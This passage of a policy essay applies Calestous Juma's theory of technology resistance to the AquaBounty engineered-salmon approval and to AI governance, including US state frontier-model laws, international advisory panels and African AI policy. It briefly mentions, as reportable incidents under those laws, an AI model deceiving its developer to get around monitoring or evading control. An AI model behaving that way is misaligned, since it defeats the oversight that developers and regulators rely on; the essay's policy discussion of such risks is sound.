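By then, environmental and fishing groups had sued. In *Institute for Fisheries Resources et al v. Burwell et al*, federal judge Chhabria (2020) ruled that the FDA's analysis was incomplete. The agency had said it needed to estimate both the probability that engineered salmon would establish themselves in the wild and the probability of harm if they did. It showed carefully that the fish were unlikely to escape, survive and breed, but did not work out what would happen to wild salmon if they did. Chhabria ordered the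 agency to finish the analysis. Food & Beverage Insider's *FDA ordered to reassess environmental impacts of genetically engineered salmon* reports that he left the approval in place because revoking it would probably have meant destroying the fish.

The FDA issued an amended assessment in September 2024 and again found no significant impact, according to its *AquAdvantage Salmon* page. Three months later, AquaBounty (2024) announced that it had run short of cash and would close its last working farm and cull the remaining fish. It sold the rights to the salmon in March 2025.

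### What Juma's method would have changed

Juma's book came out four years before the ruling, so applying his general advice to the case is an inference. The FDA had estimated how likely the engineered fish were to establish themselves in the wild, but not how likely or severe the resulting harm to wild salmon would be. Separating hazard from risk, as in Juma's method, would have meant assessing that harm too, which the environmental groups also demanded in their lawsuit.

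Comparing AquaBounty's salmon with the practice they would replace might have helped the company. Most farmed salmon grow in net pens in coastal waters, where they can escape, pass diseases to wild fish and pollute the water. AquaBounty's fish had to stay in tanks on land, and supporters hoped their faster growth would make such farms competitive. The FDA had to decide whether the product was safe and effective, but Juma would also have asked whether raising these fish on land was better than farming salmon in net pens.

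It is harder to say how much the delay in approval hurt AquaBounty. Clark's *The One That Got Away* (ProPublica, 2025) found that the company never made a profit. In its *Form 10-K* for 2025, AquaBounty blames inflation and other rising costs for halting construction of a large farm in Ohio, and says these also hurt its chances of raising money through bonds. Agri-Pulse's *GE salmon company AquaBounty shuts down operations* points to litigation and a lack of consumer acceptance, while *Aquabounty Shutters GE Salmon Facility*, by the campaign group Friends of the Earth, stresses that large food retailers rejected the fish. With a quicker approval, the company might have had time to win over buyers, or it might have failed sooner.

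The FDA already had something like the flexible regulation Juma wanted. It approved particular sites on particular conditions, and AquaBounty had to apply again before it could farm in Indiana. Continuous assessment works only if someone rechecks the original assumptions, but the agency relied on its first assessment when it approved the Indiana farm, so the gap in the analysis carried over. Chhabria warned that if the agency did not study the consequences of establishment at the start, it might never do so.

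None of this would have stopped the Alaskan delegation from opposing the salmon. Murkowski's office cited the possible effects on the state's commercial fishing industry in *Murkowski Welcomes Court Ruling Declaring GE Salmon Unlawful* (2020), and better risk assessment would not have given Alaskan fishermen a reason to want the fish. Juma's remedy was to share the gains, but it is hard to see what AquaBounty could have offered them.

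### The line between flexibility and precaution

Thierer liked Juma's call for flexibility but thought Juma never clearly distinguished it from a full precautionary regime. The best reply combines two of Juma's ideas. Governments should adopt rigid laws only when they have evidence of harm, and use standards they can revise while the evidence is still coming in. They should also refuse a product only if it compares badly with what people already use.

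This helps regulators, but it assumes that they can correct their mistakes. They can tighten a standard for fish tanks after an escape, but they may not be able to remove a breeding population from the sea. Juma had seen the harm that Nile perch did to Lake Victoria. Where harm would be severe and permanent, the case for precaution is stronger than he usually allowed. He accepted that synthetic biology and gene editing carried a risk of "catastrophic consequences", but said only that leaders would have to balance it against the benefits.

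### Keeping up with fast technologies

Thierer also pressed Juma on the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Juma complained that political leaders still thought linearly while technology advanced exponentially. In his texts, he advised governments to start writing rules while a technology is still in development, keep the details out of legislation and employ people to watch for emerging technologies. These measures would shorten the delay, but officials might still not keep pace with exponential change.

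The gap can also hurt the innovator, as it did with the salmon. After AquaBounty applied to the FDA, it waited fourteen years for the agency to publish guidance, and it couldn't sell the fish in the meantime. If the law had allowed sales by default, the public would have carried the risk while the agency caught up. Juma's co-evolutionary approach does not settle who should bear the burden of the delay.

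*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate and private, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across society. Juma expected opposition to be strongest when people saw the risks as near and the benefits as distant. If both are right, public alarm will often peak before the real harms appear, and regulators will need to keep monitoring a technology after public concern has faded.

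### Whether regulators can resist capture

Bates doubted that regulators could resist interest groups, and Juma's published reply to him did not address this. Some of Juma's proposals make the problem worse. Juma and Serageldin wrote that the function of regulation is to promote innovation while protecting health and the environment, which gives an agency a reason to side with the companies it oversees. They also listed the impact on traditional industries among the risks to assess. A dairy lobby could have used that criterion to keep margarine off the market without making any false claims about health.

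Juma's best answer to the influence of interest groups was openness. He wanted institutions of scientific advice to be transparent and to draw on citizens and "diverse sources of expertise". The panel wanted lay people and non-governmental groups on official scientific committees. These measures would make it harder for one interest group to control what the regulator hears, though they would not remove such groups. But regulators may resist them. Van Zwanenberg describes how many agencies and industry bodies have responded to demands for wider participation by insisting that regulation is a technical matter.

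The salmon case gives Juma's answer some support. The FDA had to keep much of AquaBounty's application confidential, which limited public comment. Opponents also complained that the 2010 advisory committee needed more experts in fisheries and ecology. Ten years later, the judge sent the assessment back because the FDA had not worked out how the fish would affect wild salmon.

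## How Juma's proposals compare with AI governance today

Juma said little about AI, mostly in 2016 while promoting his book. He told Spooner that machines could already learn some tasks faster than society could retrain the workers who did them. He called this "largely unprecedented" and said that technologies "will need to be governed differently", but he did not say how. The remark was unusual for Juma, who thought fights over new technology had hardly changed in 600 years. He was suggesting that AI, robotics and gene editing might give people less time to adjust than earlier inventions had.

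In the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?*, Juma also noted that Bill Gates agreed with Elon Musk that AI could be one of our biggest existential threats, while Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's head of research, disagreed. He told Spooner that Gates and the Cambridge scientist Martin Rees were urging society to reflect deeply on such technologies. Juma did not take sides. He said the point was "not to oppose the technology" but to find a new way of living with it.

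At least one reader, Bates, applied the book to AI straight away, writing that Juma's stories made him wonder whether future generations would be bemused by his own concerns about AI. That is a fair question, but if he had read nine histories of products like asbestos instead, he would have wondered whether they would be bemused by his lack of concern. Today's AI laws and advisory bodies all came after Juma's death, so comparing them with his proposals means inferring what his general advice implies.

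### State laws on frontier models

In September 2025, California passed a law on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and New York and Illinois followed. AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) closely matches the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

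These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
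|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | From 2028 |
| Yearly official advice on updating the law | From 2027, on key definitions | From 2028 | From 2029 |

Much of this resembles the flexible regulation Juma wanted. The state laws leave out the details, like the European rules that his African Union panel admired, but under the state laws each company writes its own standard. The yearly advice is a form of continuous assessment, though officials can only recommend changes to the main definitions, not make them. If a model below the computing threshold turned out to be dangerous, the legislature would have to amend the law.

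One clause in the laws comes close to Juma's idea of comparing a new product with what people already use. It excludes risks from information a model provides if people can already get that information in much the same form from another source. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook therefore adds no catastrophic risk as the laws define it.

The incident reports are of limited use as evidence because three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve harm that has already happened. These are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that does the same, and a catastrophe itself. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer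 would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Regulators get some earlier evidence because large developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and send in summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using models internally.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois audits as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An outside check is worth having, since a judge had to order the FDA to fill the gap in its salmon assessment. But the audit tests compliance with the law, including whether the developer follows its own framework,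 and a company could fully comply with a weak framework.

Juma's panel found that African agencies were short of staff and money. New York's RAISE Act addresses this kind of shortage by making large developers pay for a new oversight office in proportional shares. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the office, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

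Juma relied on openness to guard against capture, and the laws do less well on this. All three exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and the public gets anonymised totals once a year. Some secrecy is sensible when a report describes a security flaw. But *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how American nuclear secrecy after 1945 blocked legitimate research and stifled political debate, and did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

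None of the three laws requires developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, whereas AquaBounty had to win federal approval before it could sell its fish.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem these laws face. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

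Juma's preference for standards that officials can revise addresses the first danger well, because a rule is less likely to become entrenched if someone has to review it every year. It also lets governments act sooner, which helps with the second. But *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) warns that when governments act quickly, developers may move to more permissive jurisdictions. A flexible rule can still drive a company away, and may be more likely to if the company can't predict next year's version.

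The state laws add to Juma's approach by using regulation first to produce the evidence for later rules. Juma wanted officials to revise rules as evidence came in, but much of the evidence about AI is held by a few companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of agreement among AI researchers, therefore asks policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting" by frontier developers. Such reporting suits Juma's co-evolutionary approach better than waiting for proof of harm would.

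### Who advises governments on AI

Juma wanted science advisers inside presidential offices, but much of the new advice on AI is international. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity, and their yearly report is supposed to summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The *International AI Safety Report* serves a similar purpose and was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Governments and international organisations nominated some of them, but the experts had full discretion over the report's content.

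A global panel's independence avoids a weakness in Juma's plan, since presidential advisers depend on the leader's goodwill. But it can't tell a health ministry whether a particular diagnostic system works in its clinics. Someone in the country has to do that, so Juma's advisers would still be useful.

Juma worried that governments heard only fearful voices about transgenic crops. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined African governments' speeches, press releases and national AI strategies, and found that the governments were highly attentive to AI's opportunities but paid comparatively little attention to its safety. An adviser on AI may therefore have to raise risks with a leader who is already enthusiastic, which would be a different job from the one Juma imagined.

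### Who has a say

Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, complains that debates about AI seldom address who will win and who will lose. He cites a UN advisory body's finding that seven countries belonged to all the prominent international AI governance efforts it examined, while more than a hundred belonged to none. In July 2026 the UN convened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva for all 193 member states, according to the Business & Financial Times' *From AI governance to human leadership* (2026). This is inclusion in the discussion, and it is an improvement for most of the countries that belonged to none of those efforts.

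However, the seats belong to governments, and a dialogue has no power to stop anyone. The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that much of the world's population is not involved in its conversation either, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a stronger form of inclusion in 1976, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts. Biologists at Harvard and MIT wanted to do research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The mayor called a public hearing, and the city set up a review board that met in public twice a week through the autumn. Scientists explained their plans to non-specialists, who knew that the city might ban the research if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. The city allowed the research in February 1977, with inspections and a biohazards committee that went beyond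 federal requirements. Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

This supports Juma's view of participation better than most of his own examples do. The residents could have refused the risk, but they accepted it on stricter terms. It is only one city, and its two great research universities might have attracted the industry anyway, but the strict rules evidently did not drive the industry out.

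Companies building AI data centres have met less agreement. *AI Provokes Popular Rebellion* (Bello, 2026) describes communities around the world that oppose data centres to protect their jobs and water. A data centre's neighbours face the harms now, while many of the benefits go elsewhere or arrive later. Juma warned in the World Economic Forum essay that promising benefits to future generations does not placate the present one.

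### Who judges whether AI is safe for Africa

Juma thought much of the African opposition to transgenic crops came from a feeling of exclusion, and African writers now make a similar complaint about AI. In the Business & Financial Times' *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?* (2026), Paulette Watson argues that African governments and businesses need to be able to evaluate for themselves the technologies their economies increasingly depend on. Rosman, in *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026), wants South Africa to build independent capacity to evaluate AI. Juma and Serageldin similarly proposed that regional bodies train biotechnology experts to advise member states. African institutions have researchers to draw on, as their long list of contributors to Segun, Adams and colleagues' *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) indicates.

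The African Union's own AI strategy is more hopeful. In *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (Africa Is Country, 2026), Nyamnjoh and Timcke say the strategy presents AI as a way to leapfrog traditional industrialisation. They think this account leaves out debt, dependence on foreign infrastructure and uneven ownership. They are also cautious about the rival language of sovereignty, because a state that declares authority over AI may still rely on imported models and foreign cloud services.

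Juma was optimistic about leapfrogging, and his favourite example was the mobile phone. He credited Kenyan entrepreneurs with pioneering mobile money, which they called "transfer" because the banks would not let telecoms companies hold money. The entrepreneurs built a new industry on a technology invented elsewhere, and African firms might do the same with imported AI models.

Despite his enthusiasm for new technologies, Juma also thought that ownership, training and patents decide who gains from them, so his views are closer to those of Nyamnjoh and Timcke than they may seem. His proposals for joint ventures and affordable licences address the omissions they criticise. Frontier AI developers may not agree to such terms, however, since the owners of ozone-safe refrigerants conceded little.

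### Jobs that companies never fill

According to the Technology Liberation Front review of his book, Juma writes that political leaders may need "to help balance the benefits and risks of automation" (p. 284). But the people who lose out may be hard to identify if companies respond to AI by hiring fewer people instead of laying anyone off.

The usual forms of compensation would be hard to apply if AI led companies to stop recruiting rather than lay people off. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, an investigator decided whether foreign competition had caused a plant's layoffs. If a company only stops recruiting, there is no layoff to investigate and no former employee to compensate. A graduate whose applications go unanswered can't tell whether the reason is AI, a recession or a better candidate. Juma's proposal for public training in emerging fields would still help, because nobody has to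 lose a job to qualify for it.

Missing jobs would also complicate Juma's prediction about resistance. The Ottoman calligraphers shared a trade and could march together, whereas people who never got a first job have no trade association. They may express their resentment in elections before they campaign against any particular product.

Juma thought society tends to reject technologies that substitute for our humanity and welcome those that augment it. AI can do both in the same office. It can help an experienced employee, who may welcome it, and remove the reason to hire a junior one.

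Retraining has helped people leave occupations exposed to AI, mostly for less exposed work. This can continue only while enough less exposed work remains. Rosman argues that governments underestimate how quickly AI could automate cognitive work, and wants South Africa to stress-test its economic policies. This seems a reasonable way to act on Juma's remark about machines that learn faster than people can retrain.

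### Warnings from the people who build AI

In most of Juma's cases, the loudest opponents were incumbents, such as dairy farmers and salmon fishermen. AI has opponents like these, but some of the gravest warnings come from people who are building it. In May 2023, chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chesterman is surprised by how many AI developers give such warnings.

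Juma's theory does not explain this well. These people's incomes and status depend on the new technology, so they stand to lose if their warnings lead governments to restrict it. If "loss" were widened to include every harm that anyone might fear, including death, the theory could account for their warnings, but it would no longer distinguish a dairy lobby from a toxicologist.

AI companies might welcome rules that burden their rivals, much as DuPont supported limits on CFCs once it expected to profit from the substitutes. This motive may explain some corporate statements, but telling the public that your own product might cause human extinction is a damaging way to win such rules. The state laws also give large developers little advantage over small ones, since the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

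Biotechnology is a closer precedent. In the mid-1970s, Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain recombinant DNA experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and many colleagues complied. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, such self-restraint is rarely enough by itself, and the rules for this research lasted because people outside science helped write them.

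Juma allowed for warnings like these. He held that concern often comes from well-informed people, and he cited Gates and Rees respectfully. But he had no remedy for such concerns. Owning a share in an AI company won't reassure an engineer who thinks its next model could escape control. Inclusive innovation also means sharing risks, but everyone already shares the risk of a global catastrophe.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

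Evidence-based regulation depends on learning from mistakes, but some mistakes may be too large to learn from. Juma accepted this possibility for synthetic biology and gene editing, and wanted leaders to weigh it against the benefits. In the same passage, however, he classed AI under automation. He knew about the warnings that AI could pose an existential threat, but the task he gave political leaders on AI was mainly about jobs.

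The state laws now list help with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks of AI, so anyone who accepts Juma's concern about synthetic biology has a reason to extend it to AI models that could give such help. Juma usually compared a new product with existing practice. This method works for salmon farms, but it is less useful when the possible harm has no precedent and nobody can quantify its likelihood.

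How far his history applies depends partly on what kind of technology AI is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate species. If they are right, Juma's chapters on alternating current and farm machinery are a reasonable guide. His margarine story is a poor guide if AI systems can act on their own and evade control, a possibility the state laws cover. Juma's view was somewhere in between, since he expected people to react in familiar ways to a technology whose effects might be "qualitatively different" from those of the past.

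Some people worry that resistance to AI will be too weak. In Springer Nature Research Communities' *AI is already here* (2026), María Alejandra Pinero De Plaza asks whether the greatest challenge is our limited capacity to influence where AI goes. Juma's book offers little on this because he studied technologies that people fought. The polygraph would have been a useful addition because it spread despite doubts from scientists and resistance from courts. By 1983, American employers outside the federal government were giving job applicants more than a million tests a year.

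Juma gave a reason for his optimism that bears on irreversible harm. He thought the biggest danger in suppressing innovation was that it silenced people "arguing for a more open future", and he recommended "keeping the future open" through inclusive and transparent experiments. For most products, that means letting people try them. But an experiment that could end in permanent catastrophe might close the future for everyone, so his reason would favour delaying it until someone could show that the danger was remote.
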